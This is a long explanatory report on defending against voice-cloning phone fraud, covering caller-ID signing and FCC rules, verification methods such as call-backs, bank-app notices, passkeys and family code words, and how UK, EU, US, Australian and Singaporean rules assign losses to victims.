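Other carriers could refuse calls from such companies, but they would lose money, since they are paid for the calls they carry, whatever the purpose. Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, told the FCC, "Originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." Numeracle would benefit if carriers had to use outside firms to vet callers, but ZipDX also complained that some companies entitled to sign calls accept any customer who pays the bill. The FCC now believes that the desire for revenue deters some providers from doing even the most basic checks on the companies that send them calls.

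The carrier that grades a call also earns money from it. If it honestly gives a C, the receiving company may block or label the call, which displeases the carrier's customer. Carriers have faced little penalty for giving a false A, since the industry body STI-GA has never, on its own initiative, permanently removed a company for doing so. The loss from a fraudulent call falls on the person who answers it and, in some countries, on a bank.

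### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Caller ID showed a number linked to a local Democratic organiser who had nothing to do with the calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls, and the FCC later fined him $6 million.

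Lingo Telecom gave nearly 4,000 of these calls an A-level attestation without checking that its customer had the right to use the number displayed. The signatures were technically valid, so a receiving company that checked one would have found nothing wrong, whether the voice was cloned or a human impression.

The case also shows that the system is good at tracing calls. About two weeks after voters received the calls, New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named the Texas company that had placed them, though the primary was over by then. Under an FCC order of 21 August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to give an A only when it had itself supplied the number to the caller. This test is much stricter than the standards require, and the FCC cites the order as one of the models for the checks it proposed for all carriers in 2026.

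### Tracing and blocking

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN argue that it is valuable mainly because of how telephone companies and investigators use the signatures. According to the FCC's second triennial report on the technology (2025), as cited in the May proposal, besides deterring spoofing, signatures help investigators trace calls and help software decide which calls to block or label.

Without a signature, investigators trace a call backwards by asking each company which company passed the call to it. A signature immediately identifies the company that put the call onto the network or, with a C-level attestation, often the one that received it from abroad. The sooner investigators reach the source, the more likely it is that the records still exist and that the fraudsters are still using the same carrier.

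The signer's identity matters more than the grade for deciding which calls to block. The technical standard anticipated that signing companies would acquire reputations, so that a receiving company could treat calls from a careless signer with suspicion whatever their grade. TransNexus recommends the same approach. Many A grades come from the worst carriers, so a receiving company that trusted the grade and ignored the signer would let through many of the calls it wants to stop.

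But tracing helps only if somebody acts on the result. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, told the FCC that investigators had repeatedly traced scam robocalls to a provider called SK Teleco. They notified the companies carrying its calls, but those companies kept carrying them. Sanctioned providers also return under new names. The Industry Traceback Group, which does the tracing, reported that some groups of providers appear to be a single business, and that a small number of providers kept signing calls after losing their certificates.

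Blocking software is also weak against cloned voices because it relies largely on recognising patterns, such as thousands of short calls from one number. Someone who clones a grandson's voice and rings one grandmother produces no such pattern, and a signature on the call barely helps the software detect the fraud.

### Robocalls and losses

If signatures had cut fraud substantially, robocalls or losses should have fallen as more calls were signed. Robocalls have not visibly fallen. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that Americans receive billions of illegal robocalls a month. The share of calls arriving signed rose by 17 percentage points between September 2025 and August 2026, yet in each of the four months in the table above, TransNexus described robocalls overall as unchanged or roughly level with the month before. Robocalls made up 3.2 per cent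 of calls in August 2026.

The losses from online crime that Americans reported to the FBI grew by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, even though the largest carriers were already signing 85 per cent of the call traffic between them in 2023. Complaints about government impersonation, which often relies on phone calls, nearly doubled in 2025.

These totals are a crude test. The FBI's figures include fraud by email, social media and fake investment sites, which signed telephone numbers could not prevent. Fraud might also have grown faster without signatures. A better test would compare customers of carriers that sign nearly all calls with customers of carriers that sign few, to see which group loses more to callers who display a false number. The best before-and-after evidence for any caller ID measure still comes from TalkTalk in the UK, but it concerns blocking calls from abroad, not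 signing them.

Fraudsters may also have changed their methods. The FCC says that bad actors get around measures against robocalls by obtaining large quantities of phone numbers. A caller who holds thousands of real numbers doesn't need to spoof any. Signatures could therefore have reduced spoofing without reducing fraud, though none of the figures above measure the two separately. This helps explain why the FCC's recent rules cover who may obtain numbers as well as who may sign calls.

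### What the FCC proposed and adopted

From December 2025 the FCC took six steps that bear on these weaknesses. By November 2026 it had turned two of them into rules.

| Date | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Adopted | All internet-based telephone companies with direct access to numbers must certify their compliance on robocalls, public safety and national security |
| March 2026 | Proposed | Similar duties for every provider that receives numbers, directly or through another company |
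| April 2026 | Proposed | Carriers must identify their customers and verify the information |
| May 2026 | Proposed | Checks on upstream carriers, stricter attestation, fewer exemptions |
| July 2026 | Proposed | Tighter entry to the Robocall Mitigation Database and easier removal from it |
| November 2026 | Adopted | New national-security certifications, and a bar on direct access to numbers for three Chinese carriers |

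The May proposal comes closest to addressing the 25 carriers in ZipDX's sample, because it targets the companies that accept their calls. The existing rule requires a carrier to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that an upstream provider (a company that sends it calls) is not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The FCC would extend this duty to every illegal call, regardless of volume, and specify what the carrier must do.

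The carrier would first collect details of the upstream provider's owners, finances, real business address and any investigations in the past five years. It would check the provider's standing with the FCC, confirm that its telephone numbers and email addresses work, and speak to at least one of the people who run it. It would also look for signs that the provider is a past offender using a new name. After that, it would have to monitor the provider's calls and refuse it service if it was probably a source of illegal calls. The FCC thinks such checks are more feasible for upstream providers than for end customers, because there are about 11,000 providers and 471 million retail telephone connections.

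These duties would change carriers' incentives only if breaking them cost more than the traffic earns. The FCC asked whether to hold a carrier responsible when the carrier "knew or should have known" that an upstream provider was using it for illegal calls. It also asked how quickly a carrier must act on a warning, and suggested a limit of 30 days. ZipDX argued for 72 hours. A robocall campaign can reach many people in 30 days. The proposal relies on FCC enforcement and on carriers cutting one another off. Unlike the British rule for payment firms, it does not provide for repaying victims.

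The FCC would write the three attestation grades into its own rules and specify what a carrier must know before giving each one. It would also repeal extensions that let some carriers delay signing, and forbid carriers to accept unsigned calls over internet-based networks or to deliberately route calls through equipment that removes signatures. The repeal and the bans would increase the share of calls that arrive signed, but they wouldn't stop a carrier from giving every call an A, so they depend on the stricter grading rules and the upstream checks.

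Even if the FCC adopted the upstream checks at the end of 2026, they would take effect at least 12 months after publication, and carriers would have a further six months to review the providers they already serve. The customer identification proposal would put duties on the carrier that deals directly with the caller, which is the only carrier that could stop a failure like the one in New Hampshire at the start.

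Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so a company removed from it is largely cut off from the American network. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposes audits and new ways to keep removed companies from returning. The FCC had said in May that it was looking into whether some people set up dummy entries that fraudsters can use to start sending calls quickly.

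### The November vote on access to numbers

Until December 2025, the FCC's certification duties applied only to new applicants for direct access to numbers. The FCC then extended them to companies that already had direct access. In March, the FCC (2026) proposed also covering companies that get their numbers through someone else.

Direct access lets internet-based phone companies get numbers from the US administrators without going through another carrier. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Weighs New Security Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026), the FCC created this route in 2015 to lower costs and increase competition, and extra screening could offset some of the savings.

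On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The rules also require new and existing holders of direct access to submit new national-security certifications (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The ban also covers internet-based providers that use equipment from companies on the FCC's security blacklist, such as Huawei and ZTE (Hawkins, 2026, *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers*). Three days after the vote, China's Ministry of Commerce called on the United States to reverse the ban and threatened countermeasures.

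The FCC gave two reasons for the ban, national security and scam calls, and the scam-call case is weaker. Hawkins notes that protecting telephone networks from espionage is a somewhat different problem from stopping scams. None of the coverage figures or samples above shows that the three Chinese companies are leading sources of illegal calls. The ban also would not have stopped the New Hampshire robocalls, because they displayed someone else's number and an American carrier signed them.

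A company barred from getting numbers directly can still get them from another carrier. The March proposal would apply the certification rules to companies that get numbers this way. That would add little protection against someone who rents one number from a reseller to make one call in a cloned voice, because a fully certified reseller might still not know its customer. Stopping that call would depend on the customer checks that the FCC proposed in April.

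## Does checking through a second channel stop a cloned voice?

Someone who answers a call in a cloned voice can defeat it by hanging up and contacting the supposed caller another way. This does not depend on telephone companies or on judging the voice or the number. Security specialists call it out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the caller neither chose nor controls.

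For the check to work, the person checking must choose the channel and use contact details they held before the request arrived, such as a number saved in their phone or printed on a bank card. If a caller using a cloned voice tells a mother that her daughter has been arrested, the mother can hang up and ring her daughter's saved number. That call goes to the daughter's phone and not to the fraudster, so the mother can find out whether the claim is true however good the clone is. ConsumerAffairs (2026) advises people to check the caller's claim instead of trying to work out whether the voice is fake.

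A second message or caller supplied by the first doesn't count, because one fraudster may have arranged both, as happened at Fideuram.

Relying on a lookup of the number a caller supplied is a subtler mistake, because a genuine number doesn't prove that the call came from it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2026 decision *DRN-6294610*, an international student in the UK took a call from someone posing as a police officer. The student checked the telephone numbers he had been given and was satisfied because they were real police numbers, but the fraudsters were spoofing them. Hanging up and dialling the number himself would have reached the real police.

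### Calling back, and the 159 service

A call-back shows whether the person who normally answers a number confirms the request. It takes a few minutes and may be embarrassing if the emergency is real. It fails when nobody answers, for example when the daughter who has supposedly been arrested is on a plane. In that case, *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) suggests asking another member of the family.

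A call-back also fails if a fraudster has had the person's number moved to another SIM card, because the fraudster then receives the call. According to Windows Latest (2026), Microsoft says AI lets criminals run these SIM swaps at scale and in half the time. But the fraudster still has to take over the number of the person they are imitating, which is much more work than cloning a voice.

Relatives usually have each other's numbers, but a customer who gets an alarming call from "the bank" may not know which number to ring. In the UK they can dial 159. An automated message asks which bank they want, and that bank's staff confirm whether the earlier call was genuine. Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool* lists HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander among the banks taking part. Because the number is short and the same for all of them, a customer can remember it and doesn't need to rely on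 one given by the caller.

Stop Scams UK, the group of banks, technology firms and telephone companies behind 159, launched it in 2021 and has counted over a million calls, up from the more than 400,000 reported on its website in 2024. These counts don't show how many frauds the service prevented, because some callers will have been checking a genuine call and others may have wanted their bank for another reason. No published evaluation compares the losses of people who used 159 with those of people who did not. MoneyWeek's *159*, from March 2026, remarks that few people seem to know about the number, though it cites no survey.

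### A bank app that shows who is on the line

A customer can also check without hanging up. Monzo's *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023) describes a notice in the bank's app that shows customers whether Monzo staff are currently on the phone to them. Nationwide, Starling and Revolut have similar features. At Barclays, the customer asks the caller to send a notification to the Barclays app, which a fraudster cannot do. These checks all meet the conditions for a second channel, because the customer installed the app before the call and opens it themselves.

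The notice shows only whether that bank is calling. The student deceived by the fake police officer banked with Monzo, but a notice that Monzo was not calling would not have exposed the fraud, because the caller never claimed to be from Monzo.

The feature requires a smartphone with an internet connection, and Monzo advises customers who are offline not to speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank. Callers also try to explain the notice away, for example by blaming a technical fault or saying they belong to a specialist team whose calls don't appear. Monzo tells customers that there are no such exceptions.

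In 2023 Monzo was receiving about 700 fraud reports a month through the feature. By early 2026 customers had reported more than 18,000 attempts, according to Which?, or roughly 600 a month since the launch. The reports show that people use the check during real scam calls, but not how much money it saved, because some of these customers were already suspicious and would have hung up anyway. Monzo also doesn't say how many customers lost money without looking at the notice.

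### Codes, approvals and passkeys

When a caller poses as a customer, the bank has to do the checking. It can send something to the phone it has on file and ask the caller to respond. A one-time code shows that the caller can see messages sent to that number or has the app that generates the code, and a cloned voice provides neither.

Codes usually fail because the real customer reads them out to a fraudster, typically one posing as the bank's fraud team. A fraudster who has moved the customer's number to another SIM card receives texted codes directly. An approval request in an app avoids both problems, because there is nothing to read out and the request goes to the device rather than the number. But people sometimes approve requests they did not start, because a caller tells them to or because, as Authsignal describes, the requests keep arriving until they give in.

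A passkey removes that weakness for signing in. The customer's device holds a private key, like the one a telephone company uses to sign a caller's number, and unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The device uses the key only with the website or app it was created for. The customer never sees the key, so they cannot read it to a caller or type it into a fake website.

In April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* describes texted codes, codes from apps and approval requests as all "inherently phishable", meaning that a fraudster can trick people into giving them away. NCSC judges passkeys to be at least as secure as these methods against every common attack.

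Field data support that ranking. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied more than 350,000 attempts to break into Google accounts in 2018. Phishers using stolen passwords made about 50,900 of these attempts, and attackers who had singled out a particular person made 453. The table shows the share of attempts that each extra check stopped. The row for security keys, small physical devices that work much like passkeys, comes from TechRadar's *Google proves that recovery numbers are crucial for account security*.

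| Extra check | Phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text | 96% | 76% |
| Approval request on the device | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% |

Questions about things the user knows, such as a secondary email address, stopped as few as 10 per cent of phishing attempts, so call centres that fall back on security questions may get little protection from them.

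Targeted attacks are the closest parallel to voice-cloning attacks, since the attacker has researched one person. By these figures, about one in four targeted attacks gets past text codes, and about one in ten gets past device approvals. The estimates rest on only a few hundred attempts, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, found a smaller gap in work accounts run on Microsoft's systems. Among 7,861 accounts whose passwords had leaked and which attackers had tried to enter, texted codes failed in 1.66 per cent of cases and app notifications in 0.97 per cent. Across all accounts, having any second check was associated with a 99.22 per cent lower risk of break-in. That figure probably slightly overstates the benefit, because organisations that switch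 on a second check are likely to be more careful in other ways. The researchers worked for Microsoft and were assessing its own product.

Both studies cover account sign-ins rather than phone calls. Codes probably work less well on calls, because a fraudster can talk the customer into revealing one. Both studies also predate today's automated phishing tools.

These checks also lock out honest people. When Google challenged legitimate users, 52 per cent failed to sign in on that attempt, though 97 per cent got in soon afterwards. In one experiment, 38 per cent did not have their phone with them. Passkeys seem to cause less trouble. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes them, reports that 93 per cent of passkey sign-ins succeed, compared with 63 per cent for other methods, and that they take 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2. Its figures come from companies that had already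 adopted passkeys. Passkeys also save organisations the charge for each text message. The NCSC reports that the British government expects to save several million pounds a year by replacing texted codes with passkeys in its own services.

Just over half of active Google users in the UK had a passkey by 2026, according to Biometric Update. In September 2026, Microsoft began making passkeys the default for organisations that use its sign-in service, and it will stop delivering codes by text or phone call on 1 February 2027.

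Passkeys move the weak point to the procedure for people who have lost their device. Google Cloud describes attackers who clone executives' voices from speeches and interviews, then use the clones in urgent calls to company help desks. An attacker who persuades the help desk to reset an executive's account does not need to defeat the passkey. Voice phishing of all kinds accounted for 23 per cent of the cloud-related security incidents in Google Cloud's 2026 report. A help desk can apply the same principle as the mother by ringing the executive on the number in the staff directory before it resets anything.

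Nor does a passkey help when Ruth signs in herself and sends her savings to a fraudster.

### A second approver

A company rule that two people must approve a payment adds a check on whether the request is legitimate only if the second person checks it independently. If the approver only takes a colleague's word that the chief executive wants the money sent, the payment has two signatures but no more evidence behind it. The approver has to contact the chief executive separately or check the request against a written rule.

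Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026) advises its business clients to give nobody sole authority over payments, to require independent verification through a second channel, and to keep the normal controls for urgent payments and new recipients. It also warns that approval procedures alone are usually not enough, because attackers create urgency and secrecy so that staff will make an exception. A junior employee who hears the chief executive's cloned voice waive the rule may feel unable to refuse.

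The rule takes time and needs a second authorised person, which a firm with one bookkeeper may not have. It works best when nobody can waive it by telephone, for example when the bank's system holds a payment until a second employee signs in on their own device. Citi's guidance is a bank's advice, and no published trial compares fraud losses at companies with and without the rule.

### A family code word

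A code word is a secret that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when someone calls in an emergency. The caller gives it on the same line, so it isn't a second channel, but it too relies on something the family settled before the call. Cloning someone's voice from public recordings doesn't reveal the word. The New York grandmother's grandson always called her "Gramma Beth", and the nickname in effect served as an unplanned code word.

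The FBI, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, recommend a code word, which costs nothing. But it proves only that the caller knows the word, and *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* notes that relatives can forget it, strangers can overhear it and trusted friends can pass it on. A real grandson who has just crashed a car may forget the word, so a wrong answer should lead to a call-back rather than a refusal to help.

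The same article describes a blogger's attempt to solve these problems with the kind of app that generates sign-in codes. Every member of the family stores the same secret key, and their phones all calculate the same six digits, which change every 30 seconds. During a call, each person reads out half. An overheard code soon expires, and someone guessing three digits has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But the caller needs their phone, and impostors often claim to be on a borrowed one. A family that accepted that excuse would lose the protection, but always refusing it would mean turning away a relative who had really lost their phone. Everyone in the family, including grandparents, also has to install the app.

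All of this is advice, and nobody has published a trial of whether code words prevent losses, or a reliable figure for how many families have one.

### Do people make the check under pressure?

The main objection to all these measures is that frightened people don't use them. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. If so, a good clone persuades the listener and also makes them less likely to call back.

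A simple calculation shows that getting people to make the check reduces fraud far more than making clones less convincing. Let *p* be the chance that the voice convinces the listener, *s* the chance that a convinced listener skips the check, and *q* the chance that the fraudster also controls the second channel. The fraud then succeeds with probability *p*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*). Suppose, using invented figures, that the voice convinces 80 per cent of listeners and the fraudster controls the second channel 2 per cent of the time. If half the convinced listeners skip the check, 41 per cent of attempts succeed. If only 5 per cent skip it, fewer than 6 per cent succeed, and even a clone that convinced everyone would raise that only to 7 per cent.

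Some evidence exists about how people behave, but none of it measures *s*. *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US adults by Credit One Bank, an American card issuer, in June 2026. Nearly half said they would not trust a message from a bank until they had called back on a known number, though this is only what people say they would do when they are not under pressure. About one in five of those aged 18 to 29 said that a familiar-looking number or email address would be enough to convince them.

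Tests on employees record what people actually did, but most are old. In *User Awareness Measurement Through Social Engineering* (2011), a tester posing as a new member of the IT department called 56 staff at six Turkish public agencies, and 38 gave their passwords. In *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011), colleagues called 50 employees three or four times each and tried to get their online banking details. Sixteen gave both username and password, and 26 refused to reveal anything.

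*Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015) reports why employees complied in similar tests. Some trusted the caller because the call came over an internal line, and said they would have refused an outside call. Another thought the voice sounded trustworthy. No tester used a cloned voice, so these employees trusted the voices of strangers.

Warnings do not reliably stop people from giving information to a fraudulent caller. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) recruited people online to play secretaries at an invented company and had an AI system telephone them for information. The researchers gave them one of four levels of warning. At the highest level, people were told that fraudsters had already deceived the company by telephone and that they were responsible for protecting its information. Some people who had been warned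 still gave information away. The participants played the part for about 15 minutes and had nothing of their own to lose, so the experiment may overstate how careless real staff would be.

More recent workplace figures look much better. Verizon's data breach report (2026) found that staff fell for simulated attacks by voice and text 40 per cent more often than for those by email, but the median failure rates were only 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent respectively, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. However, the phone figure combines calls with text messages, and Verizon's analysts had difficulty finding companies that tested their staff with voice calls. Companies that run such tests also tend to train their staff, so the 2 per cent rate is no guide to how an untrained employee would respond to a determined caller. None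 of these tests recorded how many people hung up and called back, which is the usual advice.

Knowing about a type of fraud is not enough either. AARP found that 82 per cent of US adults recognise a demand for gift cards to settle an urgent financial matter as a scam. The student in the ombudsman's case spent £3,600 on 17 gift cards in two hours, shaking and crying. The false police officer had threatened him with arrest and told him to speak to nobody and to make up a story if anyone asked. The student later said he had felt unable to verify anything. When he finally spoke to a friend, the friend recognised the scam immediately.

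Building the check into the process answers the objection, because the check then happens whether or not the victim thinks of it. Monzo first put its call notice in the app's settings menu, then decided to make it easier to find. According to Finextra, Starling displays its version on the payment screen, so a customer about to send money to someone posing as a bank employee sees "We aren't calling you" without looking for it. A company's payment system can refuse to release money until a second person approves it. Payee-name checks and payment delays also work without the victim having to do anything.

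Nationwide runs a free phone line for customers who are unsure about a payment. The building society estimates that the line prevents £300,000 of losses a month, but it can help only customers who already have doubts.

Built-in checks can still fail if they depend on honest answers from someone whom a fraudster has coached. In the student's case, the ombudsman's investigator thought that Monzo should have stepped in, but that the student would have lied and the payments would have gone ahead. The ombudsman disagreed, though neither view can be tested. He thought an automatic warning at the fourth payment would have achieved little, but that a trained employee who spoke to the student at the sixth would probably have noticed his distress and helped him realise it was a scam.

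Requiring a second person's approval avoids that problem, because the fraudster has not frightened that person. Monzo lets customers nominate a friend or relative who must approve large transfers. The student's friend would have been a good choice. But the feature is optional and applies to large transfers, and none of his card payments exceeded £250.

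## Who bears the loss when a cloned voice obtains a payment?

If a cloned voice gets past every check and nobody recovers the money, the person whose account the money left bears the loss, unless a law moves it to someone else. Such laws assign the loss based on who gave the payment instruction, whom the fraudster imitated and where the money went, and they seldom mention voices.

### The UK reimbursement requirement

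The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20* (2024) requires UK banks and other payment firms to repay customers who lose money to authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The rule covers payments made on or after 7 October 2024 over Faster Payments, the UK network for near-instant transfers. The Bank of England applies a similar rule to CHAPS, the network for large same-day payments.

Individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises can claim. A microenterprise employs fewer than ten people and has a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The money must go from one UK account to another that the victim does not control. It must also reach someone the victim did not mean to pay, or serve a purpose the victim did not intend. A mother who pays a fake lawyer to get her daughter out of jail meets this last condition even if the money reached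 the person she meant to pay.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1* (2024) sets the timetable and divides the cost. The victim has 13 months from the last payment to report the fraud. The sending firm, which holds the victim's account, has five business days to repay. It can pause this deadline while it waits for information, but must close the claim before the end of the 35th business day. It can recover half of the required repayment from the receiving firm, which holds the account the money reached. The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100, and neither firm has to cover any part of a claim above £85,000.

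A firm can also refuse a customer who fell short of a standard of caution. The Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023) expects customers to do four things:

- pay attention to any intervention by their payment firm or the police
- report the fraud promptly
- answer reasonable requests for information
- report the fraud to the police, or let the firm do so

The firm must show that the customer failed to take one of the listed steps through gross negligence, which Take Five's *Reimbursement*, a guide for British consumers, describes as a significant degree of carelessness. The list does not include ringing a relative back, so a parent who simply believed a cloned voice has met the standard, unless the parent recklessly ignored an intervention by the bank or the police.

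Firms cannot use this exception, or charge the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The vulnerability may be temporary, and firms judge it case by case. A recent bereavement could well qualify, but it is less clear whether panic caused by the fraudulent call itself would.

The rule also leaves out many payments. *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, lists among the exclusions payments to crypto exchanges and payments between two accounts held by the same person, though the second kind can qualify if the customer did not control the receiving account. Disputes over the quality or delivery of goods are also excluded. So are cash and card payments, which means the student who spent £3,600 on gift cards for someone posing as a police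 officer would have had no claim. A transfer between two customers of the same bank can also fall outside the rule, because the bank moves the money within its own books instead of over Faster Payments.

### A father sends £100,000

Suppose a fraudster clones a daughter's voice, says she has been arrested, and persuades her father to send £100,000 to an account at another UK bank. The father's bank must repay him the capped amount of £85,000, or £84,900 if it charges the full £100 excess, which is deducted after the cap is applied. The receiving bank contributes £42,450 in either case. This is half of £84,900 if the father's bank charges the excess. If it waives the excess, the receiving bank's share is half of £85,000, which is £42,500, less a £50 deduction that the rules allow.

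The father's bank may choose to refund the other £15,000, but it would bear that sum alone because a receiving bank owes nothing towards a voluntary refund.

Money recovered later goes to the banks first. Suppose they have repaid £84,900 and the receiving bank then finds £40,000 still in the fraudster's account. The two banks take £20,000 each and the father gets none of it. He receives a share only after each bank has recovered its £42,450. If all £100,000 were recovered, he would get the last £15,100 and have lost nothing.

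If the fraudster's account is in Hong Kong, neither bank has to repay the father under the reimbursement requirement, which covers only money that arrives in a UK account. The same is true if he first buys cryptocurrency through an exchange and sends that to the fraudster. In either case, he can still ask his bank for a refund.

If the father runs a company with 200 employees and sends the company's money, the company bears the loss, even when the money stays in the UK. Arup and Fideuram would have been too large to claim reimbursement. A family firm with eight employees and a turnover of €1 million could claim on the same terms as an individual.

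If the fraudster instead clones the father's voice and persuades his bank to send the £100,000, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund all of it. The £85,000 cap and the equal split don't apply, because they cover only APP fraud. The law firm Freshfields (2024) notes that gross negligence by the customer is an exception here too, but a man whose voice a fraudster copied from a public video has hardly been negligent. A bank that accepts a cloned voice therefore bears the whole loss, at least at first, so it has a stronger reason to fix its voice checks than to question a customer's unusual transfer.

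### The European Union

The EU is close to adopting a refund right that depends on whom the caller imitates. Its planned Payment Services Regulation would require a bank to refund a consumer deceived by a fraudster posing as that bank. The EU's 27 governments adopted the text unanimously on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

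Article 59 applies only if the fraudster used "communication channels attributed to" the bank, such as its telephone number or email address. The consumer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal in writing. It may refuse only if it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence, and must first invite the consumer to explain what happened.

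The father would get nothing under Article 59, because the caller posed as his daughter. If the caller had posed as his bank and displayed its number, the father would get back all £100,000, which is £15,000 more than the UK requires. A caller posing as the bank from an unknown mobile number might fall outside the article, however convincing the voice. The refund right therefore covers bank impersonation, where a cloned voice matters least, but not impersonation of relatives.

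The regulation would also slow some of these frauds. A customer who raised a spending limit by app or telephone would by default wait four hours for the new limit to take effect. A fraudster who needed the father to raise his limit would have to keep him frightened, and out of contact with his daughter, for those four hours.

The EU already protects a customer whose voice a fraudster clones to deceive the bank. A judgment of 15 October 2026, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026), strengthened that protection. A Polish customer had typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website, and a thief used them to take about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank may then seek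 the money from the customer, but it must prove the gross negligence. It may withhold an immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

Telephone companies would have to take technical and organisational measures against impersonation, including false caller numbers. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, an online platform that learns of fraudulent content and fails to remove it would be liable to the payment firms that refunded the victims. That could help banks recover the cost of an investment fraud advertised in a celebrity's cloned voice, but it would rarely help after a telephone call, which leaves no post for a platform to remove.

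### The United States

In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments, protects customers against transfers that someone else started without authority. It does not require a refund when a customer was deceived into sending the money, so the father would bear his loss. If someone posing as a banker tricked him into revealing a passcode and then used it to make the transfer, the transfer would be unauthorised and the bank would have to refund most or all of it, depending on how quickly he reported the theft.

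Regulation E may not protect a customer whose cloned voice deceives a bank's call centre, because it excludes wire transfers and most one-off transfers ordered by telephone. State commercial law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised wire transfer unless the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer. A bank that relied on a voiceprint alone would have to defend that procedure as reasonable, and the tests by Hong and colleagues would make this harder. Regulation E would apply if the fraudster used the call to get into the customer's online account and sent the money from there.

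Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, goes a little further than the law. Since June 2023 its rules have required member banks to refund some customers who paid a fraudster posing as their bank, a government agency or a company they already used. A grandmother who paid someone posing as her grandson does not qualify. The network can change these rules, and customers cannot easily find out exactly what they cover. In December 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator sued Zelle's operator and three large banks over their handling of fraud. It dropped the case in March 2025, and New York's attorney general sued the operator that August.

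### Australia

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework makes compensation depend on whether a company met its duties to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. On 28 May 2026 the government designated banks, telecommunications companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors covered. Most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page published by ASIC, the country's financial conduct regulator, so someone deceived before then cannot rely on them.

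According to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*, several of the duties require a company to take "reasonable steps", which a code for each sector will specify. The father could complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority about his bank, his telephone company or a platform, or he could sue for damages. Either way, he would succeed only if a company had failed in its duties. If every company had taken reasonable steps, he would bear the loss, whether the caller had posed as his daughter or as his bank.

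The government has proposed an exception for small sums, under which companies would automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The firm also reports penalties of up to A$50 million for each breach of the framework. Consumer groups still think the scheme is too weak. In a joint submission published by Consumer Action (2026), an Australian legal and advocacy service, they warned that a weak framework would leave victims with no chance of compensation.

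The framework deals with attempts to deceive consumers, so it is poorly suited to cases where someone clones a customer's voice to deceive a bank. Customers in those cases depend mainly on the ePayments Code, which covers unauthorised payments and binds the banks that have signed up to it.

### Singapore

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, also makes compensation depend on a breach, but covers much less. It applies when a fraudster posing as a legitimate organisation gets a customer to enter login details on a fake website, then uses those details to take money. If the bank failed in one of its listed duties, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company did not, the telephone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

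The framework does not cover payments that customers make themselves, so the father would have no claim under it. A call from someone posing as a banker would be covered only if it led the customer to a fake website, because the framework also excludes people who read out their details over the telephone. The telephone companies' duties concern text messages, so a company would not have to pay for a loss because it carried a call in a cloned voice. A customer whose cloned voice deceives a bank has to rely on separate guidelines about unauthorised payments.

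The table shows when each regime would give the victim a refund.

| Regime | Cloned relative persuades the customer to pay | False banker deceives the customer | Cloned customer deceives the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, in force since October 2024 | Yes, up to £85,000 | Yes, up to £85,000 | Yes, in full, under older law |
| EU, final vote due December 2026 | No | Yes, in full, if the caller used the bank's apparent channels | Yes, in full, under existing law |
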